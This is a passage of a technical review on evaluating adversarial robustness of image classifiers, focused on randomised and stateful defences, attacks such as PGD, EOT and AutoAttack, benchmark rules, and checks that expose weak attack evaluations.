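# Randomness, State and Memorisation in Adversarial Defences, and What They Do to Robustness Tests

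## What a robustness test assumes about the classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A classifier may label a photograph "deer", then label it "truck" after changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this problem to testing, because it is hard for researchers to attack their own defences properly, and a defence that nobody has attacked properly looks strong.

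A robustness test measures how often a classifier stays correct when an attacker chooses the inputs. Nearly all such tests assume that the classifier is a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the test images are new to it. Some defences are not fixed functions because they draw random numbers at each prediction, keep a record of past queries or adjust themselves to incoming data. Some models were also trained on the test images. A standard test still produces a robustness score in these cases, but the score can be badly wrong.

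### What the attacker may do

A test result has meaning only relative to a threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, which may be bare labels or include confidence scores. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Robustness against a white-box attacker also implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

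The limit on what the attacker can do is usually a distance. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label, $x'$ for the altered image, $D$ for a measure of distance between images and $\varepsilon$ for the largest distance allowed. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier $f$ moves away from the correct label. The worst-case loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right].$$

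The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one image, and the expectation averages this over images. Most papers report robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly for every $x'$ within the limit. It follows the same idea but uses a count in place of the loss.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual limit on an attack is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ distance, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8. If one value in the deer photograph is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128. Changes this small are enough to ruin an undefended network's accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*,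 2020), includes an ordinary network for comparison. The project's software page lists that network's accuracy as 94.78% on untouched images and 0.00% under attack.

### The standard attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst $x'$ in small steps. Starting from the original image or a random point near it, it repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),\,y\big)\Big),$$

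where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ moves the result back inside the allowed region if it has strayed outside. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down. With a step of 2, the value of 120 might go to 122, then 124, and on to 128, where $P$ holds it.

PGD takes little compute and often works, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to how good the defence is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two causes: the fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident in the right answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing its raw output scores by a constant,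 which changes no label and so leaves the classifier effectively the same. Before the division, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel and PGD achieved little. Afterwards, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. In this kind of failure, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If it is not, Auto-PGD halves the step and returns to the best image found so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box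 search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

### Why the score is only an upper bound

An attack that finds an adversarial example for an image proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none shows only that this attack failed. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weaker attack makes the defence look better. Computing the exact value is impractical for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

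A demonstration on the RobustBench software page shows that the same model's measured robust accuracy can change with the attack. The model labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack. Plain PGD leaves 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58%. The first version of Auto-PGD leaves 27, and the second finds an adversarial example for one of those, leaving 26, or 52%.

The published robust accuracy of a defence by Xiao and colleagues was 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% with AutoAttack, and 7.40% when they gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. They had become suspicious because Square Attack, a black-box attack with no access to gradients, lowered accuracy by over ten percentage points more than the gradient-based attacks did. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so when a black-box attack does better, something is probably masking the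 gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved.

Testing on random inputs cannot replace a strong attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. They therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences.

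### Where the standard test breaks down

A PGD test assumes that the classifier is a function $f(x)$ of the image alone. It therefore assumes that a gradient computed at the current image will be useful at the next step, that losses computed at different times can be compared to choose the best image, and that a final image that fooled the model during the search will fool it again.

A randomised classifier is $f(x; r)$, where $r$ stands for random numbers drawn afresh at each prediction. A gradient attack computes a direction that raises the loss under one draw of $r$, but the draw has changed by the next step, so successive steps may partly cancel. Randomness also makes it harder to compare candidate images. Auto-PGD keeps the image with the highest loss and returns to it after each halving of the step size, but that image may have the highest loss only because of the draw. It can then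 fail to fool the classifier under a new draw. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws.

Black-box attacks normally expose gradient masking, but they help less with randomised models, which Carlini and colleagues named in 2019 as the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. This weakens the AutoAttack warning just described, which depends on Square Attack doing better than the gradient attacks. If noise makes both less effective, Square Attack may not do better, and the warning may not appear. AutoAttack does have separate checks that notify the user when it cannot reliably handle a type of model.

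A defender may legitimately keep $r$ secret. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a secret, like an encryption key, as long as the attacker knows its distribution. They reject a single fixed random vector added to the network's output, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Randomised defences come in four main kinds:

- Random input transformations resize, shift, crop or otherwise alter the image at random before the classifier receives it.
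- Random weights put the chance inside the network, for instance by adding noise to its parameters or switching off some of its units at each prediction.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the label that wins the vote, which can also yield a mathematical certificate.
- Purification adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model, a model trained to produce realistic images, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise.

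A stateful classifier is $f(x; s)$, where $s$ is whatever the system has stored. Answering query $x_t$ changes the state from $s_t$ to some $s_{t+1}$ that depends on $x_t$, so testing the classifier alters it. A search like Square Attack sends thousands of near-copies of one image, and a defence that logs queries can detect the pattern and start refusing or giving false answers. Two losses measured at different times then come from different classifiers. A white-box attacker can avoid some of this by working on a private copy and resetting $s$ before every query, but the resulting image must still succeed against the live system in whatever state it is in.

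Most evaluations begin by running the clean images through the classifier to measure ordinary accuracy, and even this step can distort the results of the attack that follows. A stateful defence can store the clean images, and when a slightly altered version of one arrives later, it can look up the nearest stored image and return the label it gave that image. The same problem arises if the system processes images in a batch and lets one influence the answer for another, since the rest of the batch then acts as part of $s$.

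Memorised test data is a different problem because it can distort the score even when $f(x)$ is fixed and every step of the attack works. The error comes from testing on images the model has already memorised.

### The rules that benchmarks adopted

Organisers of public comparisons met these problems early and mostly dealt with them by exclusion. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in which submitted attacks competed against submitted models. An attack could query a model up to 1,000 times per image and received only labels. For each image, the organisers took the smallest change that fooled the model among the five best attacks. The model's score was the median size of these changes across images.

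The NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge required models to be "stateless and act one image at a time", and to be deterministic, always giving the same decision for the same input. Brendel and colleagues say the first rule guards against the replay trick, in which a model memorises the clean images and recognises the altered versions when they come back. They also planned to check that a model's decisions did not depend on earlier inputs. On determinism, they had observed that gradient masking or "intrinsic noise" easily defeats most existing attacks. One of their own baseline models included noise, but they froze it so the model's answers were still repeatable. Both rules appear on the contest's public page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*.

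*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the entry that took first place among roughly 2,000 submissions, which used ordinary residual networks with a new training method. Its mean distance was 11.41% above the runner-up's. This is a fair comparison between the entries but weaker evidence of how robust the winner was in absolute terms, because the contest limited the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries quite normal for a black-box attack, a hundred times what the contest allowed.

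RobustBench tests models against a white-box attacker and imposes three conditions, each of which Croce and colleagues justify separately. First, a model must in general have non-zero gradients. Rounding the inputs to a few levels, for example, makes gradients vanish, so the tester has to use weaker gradient-free attacks or a custom approximation that is hard to standardise. Second, the forward pass, the computation that takes an image to a label, must be fully deterministic. Noise makes gradient estimates unreliable for both white-box and black-box attacks, and EOT often but not always copes with it. If the label varies from run to run, robust accuracy also needs a new definition. Third, a model may not run an optimisation loop while it classifies, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation. The organisers of a 2018 contest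 on telling birds from bicycles had already discussed some of these limits.

RobustBench's rules do not explicitly mention state, but they define an eligible classifier as a function from one image to a set of class scores, which excludes memory of earlier queries. Croce and colleagues treat models that adapt at test time as violations of the ban on optimisation loops.

RobustBench's developers promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appeared. As of May 2026, however, the project's software page still lists all three conditions as requirements. The page notes that defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, can bring real improvement, whereas other defences that break the rules often only hinder gradient attacks. The project welcomes verifiably robust models in general, but does not exempt them from the requirement of "no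 randomness". It is unclear how significant the unchanged wording is. The rules may have survived partly because the project has been inactive. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded no change to its code between the end of March and the end of August 2025.

The rules make results comparable. Every CIFAR-10 model under the $\ell_\infty$ limit is tested with the same attacks and the same $\varepsilon$, and the organisers rerun the standard evaluation themselves. One sample entry on the software page lists a robust accuracy of 58% reported by its inventors and 53.42% under AutoAttack. With dozens of entries measured this way, a reader can tell which training methods work.

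The leaderboard's rules exclude whole classes of defence. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but judge it better than filling the list with inflated scores. That seems right for a ranking, but it leaves purification, random transformations and test-time adaptation without a common test, and a defence's absence from the list is no evidence that it is weak. AutoAttack's first large trial included randomised defences, so it was possible to run attacks on them, but there was no single procedure that one could trust across all of them. The published figure for an excluded defence usually comes from attacks its inventors chose, and checking it means building a new attack for that one system.

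## How random predictions mislead gradient attacks

Against a randomised defence, successive PGD steps can cancel out. Suppose PGD changes the deer photograph's colour value of 120 in steps of 2. Under the first draw, $r_1$, increasing the value raises the loss, so PGD moves the value to 122. Under the second draw, $r_2$, decreasing the value raises the loss, so PGD moves it back to 120. Both gradients are correct, but each is for a classifier used for only one prediction, and the attacker needs an image that fools whatever classifier the next draw produces.

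PGD makes this worse because it uses only the sign of the gradient. A colour value whose gradients nearly cancel out across draws still moves a full step every time, in a nearly random direction.

The attacker could avoid the noise by using the same random draw, $r_1$, for the whole search. PGD then makes steady progress, but only against $f(x; r_1)$, and the finished image may fail when the defence draws $r_2$.

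*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. The defence can make random predictions, which produce noisy gradients that the paper calls "stochastic gradients". It can use operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or run such a long chain of computation that the gradients vanish or explode.

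### Averaging over the draws

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker looks for the $x'$ within the allowed distance that maximises the average loss, $\mathbb{E}_r[L(f(x';r),y)]$. To do this with PGD, the attacker needs the gradient of the average loss.

Suppose the defence can make $N$ different draws, $r_1$ to $r_N$, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$. The average loss is then the sum of $p_i\,L(f(x;r_i),y)$ over all the draws. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities do not depend on $x$, so

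$$\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,L\big(f(x;r_i),y\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x;r_i),y\big).$$

The left side is the gradient of the expected loss, and the right side is the expected gradient. For continuous randomness an integral replaces the sum, and the same exchange holds for well-behaved losses. The attacker rarely needs all the possible draws, because an average over $m$ random ones estimates the right side without bias:

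$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(x;r),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(x;r_j),y\big).$$

PGD with EOT computes this average at every step and then moves as usual.

Averaging gradients over several random draws reduces the noise without changing the mean. Suppose one colour value has an average gradient of 0.1, and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $m$ samples has noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so its sign is right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. One sample gives $\Phi(0.1)$, or about 54%, a hundred give $\Phi(1)$, about 84%, and 400 give $\Phi(2)$, about 98%. Halving the noise requires computing four times as many gradients.

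A direction that is right 54% of the time can still help an attack. If all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image behave like this one and their noise is independent, a single-sample step moves about 1,658 of them the right way and 1,414 the wrong way. On average, the loss rises about 8% as much as it would with a noise-free step.

### The defences that fell to EOT

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The defences' inventors claimed white-box robustness, but none of the nine had a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, each within the threat model its inventors had chosen. Their attacker knew the distribution of a defence's random choices but could not see the values drawn.

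One of the six, by Xie and colleagues, resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then padded it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing it at random within the padding. This gave 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested attacks on a single fixed combination and on a small set of them, and the strongest left 32.8% of the originally correct images still correctly classified. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its small set of combinations. They ran EOT over the whole distribution and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, with pixel changes of at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255). They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

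Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, puts the randomness inside the network. At each prediction it switches off some units in every layer, with probabilities that depend on how active the units are, and scales up the rest to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues used many steps, with ten samples at each, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical fault in which the defence divided by numbers close to zero, making the gradients explode. Exchanging the gradient and the expectation is only approximate here, because the probabilities of the draws depend on the activations and therefore on $x$, but the approximation was evidently good enough for the attack to work.

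Guo and colleagues had proposed five image transformations. One randomly cropped and rescaled the image, another dropped random pixels and filled them in again, and a third rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. The best defences kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under the strongest attack the researchers tried. Guo and colleagues credited much of this to the attacker's ignorance of the random draws. Two of the methods are random and have no usable derivative, so EOT alone could not break them. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real transformation to compute the output but substitutes a smooth function to compute the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged. The combined attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to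 0% at the smallest distance Guo and colleagues had considered.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Defenders responded with more randomness. In 2019 Raff and colleagues published the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a large random selection of image transformations in random order, each with random settings. They reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a network on adversarial examples. Some of BaRT's transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful derivative, so for their tests the researchers trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and took gradients through the imitations, a form of BPDA.

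Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) checked how good those gradients were in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. The original code and weights were not public, so they rebuilt BaRT with help from its inventors and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The rebuilt model labelled 88.10% of clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 52.32% under PGD with EOT and the imitation networks, and to 25.24% when the attack used exact gradients wherever a transformation had them and the imitations elsewhere. Even the crude identity stand-in produced a stronger attack than the imitations, reducing accuracy to 36.49%.

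The gap was even larger on a version of BaRT that kept only the differentiable transformations. Attacks using the imitation networks left accuracy at 65.28%, while attacks using exact gradients left it at 26.06%.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the imitations fail. The imitation networks compute each output pixel only from input pixels fewer than 11 places away. A crop can move a pixel much farther than that in an image 224 pixels wide, so the networks cannot reproduce crops. The inventors also trained them on untouched images, but during an attack they receive images already altered by other transformations. BaRT chains several transformations, and one bad gradient can make the gradient of the whole chain wrong. EOT cannot fix these problems, because averaging removes random error but not error that every sample shares.

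These figures come from a reconstruction of BaRT on a smaller dataset, so they do not measure the original's accuracy on ImageNet. They do show that the method used to test the original could make a weak defence look about twice as robust as it is under a better attack.

An attack could be weak even with correct gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues next built the strongest defence of this type they could, choosing from 33 differentiable transformations and tuning their settings by automated search. The ordinary EOT attack reduced accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.04% to 70.79%, while their own attack reduced it to 6.34%.

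Most of that difference comes from less noisy gradients and better use of them. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the network's raw class scores over the draws, then measures how far the highest wrong-class score exceeds the right class's score. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which bypass some of its layers, because those gradients agree better across draws. The third change is momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps into each new one, so that samples from many steps contribute to the current direction. All three changes mattered. The attack left 51% of images correctly classified without momentum, and 23% with momentum but the old loss.

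Even with ten-sample EOT, AutoAttack left the same defence with 85.46% accuracy, hardly below its clean accuracy. AutoAttack's attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. This is sensible for a deterministic model, but a random model may misclassify an input once by chance and classify it correctly when run again.

On CIFAR-10 the new attack improved less on ordinary EOT, leaving 29.91% of images correctly classified compared with 33.83%. A normally trained network without the defence scored 0%, which suggests that random transformations gave some protection on these small images. However, two deterministic networks with adversarial training scored 45.30% and 46.89%, while the random defence reached only 41.30% when adversarial training was added.

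### When ordinary PGD is enough

EOT became the standard tool against randomised defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether only EOT could break these defences by repeating earlier successful attacks with the number of samples set to one.

They began with a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PGD succeeded on every image both with ten steps of five samples each and with 50 steps of one sample each, which used the same number of gradients. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, both versions succeeded 99.0% of the time.

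They then reran published attacks on five defences. Three are the defences described above. The other two are k-winners-take-all (a network with a discontinuous activation function) and a statistical detector by Roth and colleagues. The gradient counts in the table are per image.

| Defence | With EOT: gradients | With EOT: success | Without EOT: gradients | Without EOT: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
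| Input transformations (Guo) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding (Xie) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning (Dhillon) | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detector (Roth) | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues summarise the attack method as using more, smaller steps. Individual cases vary, since resizing and padding was broken with fewer steps than before, at the same step size. The result for activation pruning also changes how the 2018 episode should be interpreted. Its inventors had tested the defence with one sample and one step, and the single step seems to have been the more serious weakness.

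The one-coordinate example shows why many noisy steps can replace averaging. Each single-sample step has about a 54% chance of going the right way. Over 400 steps, the right moves outnumber the wrong ones about 94% of the time, while the sign of one 400-sample average is right 98% of the time. Using only the sign of each sample loses some information but keeps most of the benefit of averaging.

The steps must be small, though. In the earlier example, the colour value starts at 120 and can move between 112 and 128. With steps of 2, four wrong moves in a row take it to the wrong limit, 112. In the long run it moves across the whole range, averages about 122 and is above 120 only 62% of the time. With steps of 0.1, it takes about 1,000 steps to drift up to 128, but then stays close to it, averaging about 127.4. Gao and colleagues also used a step size of 0.1 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 40,000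 steps for k-winners-take-all and 4,000 for the statistical detector.

Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result on noisy optimisation that supports the same conclusion. For a smooth and convex problem with a suitable step size, the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in each gradient. Averaging $m$ samples per step divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{m}$, so the second term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{mT}$. For a fixed total number of gradients, $mT$, this term is the same whether the attacker takes more samples per step or more steps.

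Attacks on neural networks are not convex problems, and with enough noise, averaging gradients over several random samples (EOT) works better than taking more single-sample steps. Gao and colleagues found this for randomised smoothing. When the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, plain PGD did well if it ran for longer. At 0.5, 1,000 single-sample steps produced the chosen wrong label for 34.8% of images, while 100 steps with ten samples each did so for 40.3%. A tester therefore has reason to try both methods. Gao and colleagues advise tuning the standard attack before building anything more elaborate, but they say their results do not make EOT unnecessary in stronger evaluations.

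### Robustness that disappears with training

A defence could add enough randomness to defeat plain PGD. The classifier then starts to make mistakes on clean images because it has never learned from images altered so heavily, so the defender has to train it on these altered images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection.

The paper calls a classifier $F$ invariant to a random transformation $t_\theta$ if $F(t_\theta(x))=F(x)$ for every image $x$ and every draw $\theta$. A perfectly invariant classifier gives the same answers with the transformation as without it, so the transformation cannot protect it. The paper uses a small model to work out what happens as a classifier approaches perfect invariance, which is less obvious.

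Each input is a number $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The undefended classifier classifies each input by the sign of $x$, and the attacker may shift $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The defence adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ to $x$. At first the classifier still uses the sign of the result, so the added mean of 1 pushes many inputs to the wrong side of zero. Training then corrects the shift by moving the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1. Finally, the defender takes a majority vote over many draws of $\theta$, which averages out the randomness and gives the sign of $x$ again.

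Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. For the undefended classifier this is $\Phi(1-\varepsilon)/\Phi(1)$. The table below gives the values of this formula and its counterparts for the other classifiers at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$. The last column gives robust accuracy, which is the share of all inputs that are classified correctly under attack.

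| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| The same, after training | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

By Gao and colleagues' measure, the defence helps at first, but the gain shrinks with training and disappears with the vote. They prove more generally that, under assumptions about how the classifier adapts, the robustness the defence provides strictly falls as invariance rises. The last column shows that the random number never raises robust accuracy in this example. It makes the classifier fail on the inputs nearest the boundary before any attack, and the remaining inputs are harder to attack.

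Gao and colleagues' experiments on Imagenette fit the theory. They used a network that labels 96.9% of clean images correctly, applied up to six of BaRT's transformations and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at one particular wrong label almost always failed before such training and succeeded far more often after it. The success rate again excludes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

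Gao and colleagues conclude that such defences appear robust because of the errors their randomness causes. They allow for two exceptions. Randomness can hinder an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries, and randomised smoothing can still certify individual decisions. They left open how robust diffusion-based purification is, because testing it was complicated and required a lot of computation.

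### Ensemble everything everywhere

These problems were well known by 2024, but a new randomised defence still had them. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a classifier that processes several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small random changes. It combines class scores from many of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from that class's scores. For each class, it then returns one of the highest remaining scores (the third highest in the released code), so that no single layer can determine the answer.

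Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at the usual limit of 8/255. These figures were high for a method that needs no adversarial training and only one pass through the network. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could interpret. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted a class produced an image resembling that class. They presented this as a side effect of robustness, and it also suggested that gradients through the model worked.

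Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the released code. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the figures that came with the code. Plain PGD with 500 steps was stronger, leaving 54.0% and 34.6%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier model and used the resulting images on the real one. This left 32.6% and 22.2%, the largest drop from any change on CIFAR-10. Adding EOT left 27.5% and 19.5%. More steps, up to 100 samples per step and a different loss function reduced the figures to 11.3% and 13.8%.

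CrossMax thus masked its gradients as well as using randomness, so EOT alone would not have exposed the weakness. The test used only 100 images per dataset, and the figures varied by about two percentage points between runs, but the drop is many times larger than that. Interpretable gradients were poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robust models have them, but so did CrossMax and ME-Net, an earlier defence that later attacks also broke.

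The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8/255 to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. In Fort's replication, the total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures of 11.3% and 13.8% come from their corrected version.

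Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with the limit enforced. He used a stronger model than the released one, with scores from all 54 layers of the network, so his figure does not contradict the corrected one. Like every attack result, it is an upper bound on robustness, and it is less than half the original claim. He also argues that some successful attacks should not count, because people make the same mistake. Given a short list of classes, a lecture audience agreed with the model that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. Two images and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence for changing how researchers count adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues examined their own adversarial images and found that only some of the changes were interpretable.

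Their remedy for the bug takes little effort. One program runs the attack and saves the final images, and a separate program evaluates them against the original images and the original defence.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

A tester who suspects that randomness is keeping an attack from finding adversarial examples can start by removing the randomness. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing one random draw and using it for every prediction. This makes the classifier deterministic, so if the attack still fails, the attack is probably broken. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall. The fixed-seed version serves only to test the attack, and its accuracy is not the defence's accuracy.

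Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of the Ensemble everything everywhere defence around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, so the random draws had caused most of the spikes. A marked local minimum remained, and an attack could get stuck in it. Averaging over draws smoothed the surface on a large scale but left small spikes.

The next check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds on more images, it had not converged. Carlini and colleagues observe that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Attacks on random defences can need more steps, and the one by Sitawarin and colleagues took over 1,000 to level off. The tester should double the number of samples per step separately,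 because more steps do not always make up for noisy gradients. For Ensemble everything everywhere, extra samples stopped helping at about 100.

A plateau shows that more computation of the same kind will not help, but it does not show whether the gradient is wrong on average, as it is with BaRT's imitation networks. To detect this error, the tester needs a classifier for which the right answer is known in advance.

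*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The tester makes randomly altered copies of each test image, some well inside the allowed distance from the original and some exactly at the limit. The tester then replaces the network's last layer with a new one trained to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial example, because it is within the limit but gets a different label from the original image. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified network. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure to find any against the original defence is not evidence that none exist.

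Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to find planted adversarial examples for at least 95% of images. They also run a random search with about as many queries, because passing the test is little evidence that an attack works if random guessing can pass it too. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. One of these tested a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken. Its attack found planted examples for only 4% of images because a setting let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With that setting corrected and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The original evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere scored 60% when Zhang and colleagues applied the test.

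Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Two flawed evaluations passed, one in which the tester had used a sound attack with the wrong labels and one in which the planted examples were too easy to find. The test can also be too hard, because the planted examples may be more difficult to find than the real ones. Four attacks that broke the defences they targeted still scored below 95% on it. Randomised networks add another difficulty, because the new layer may not separate the two groups of copies perfectly. This happened for a few images under one such defence, and Zimmermann and colleagues had to leave those images out.

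## How to score a classifier that gives varying answers

A randomised defence may label the altered deer photograph correctly 19 times out of 20 and call it a truck once. Whether the attack succeeded depends on how the tester counts. Let $p$ be the probability, over the defence's random draws, that it labels a given altered image correctly:

$$p(x')=\Pr_r\big[f(x';r)=y\big].$$

For a deterministic classifier, $p$ is always 0 or 1. For a randomised one it can be anything in between, and testers turn the values of $p$ for a whole test set into a single score in three ways:

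- One-try accuracy is the average of $p$ over the images. It is the share of correct answers when the defence classifies each image once.
- Voted accuracy is the share of images on which the right label wins when the defence makes many draws and returns the most common label. With two classes, these are the images with $p$ above one half. Some systems average the class scores instead of counting votes.
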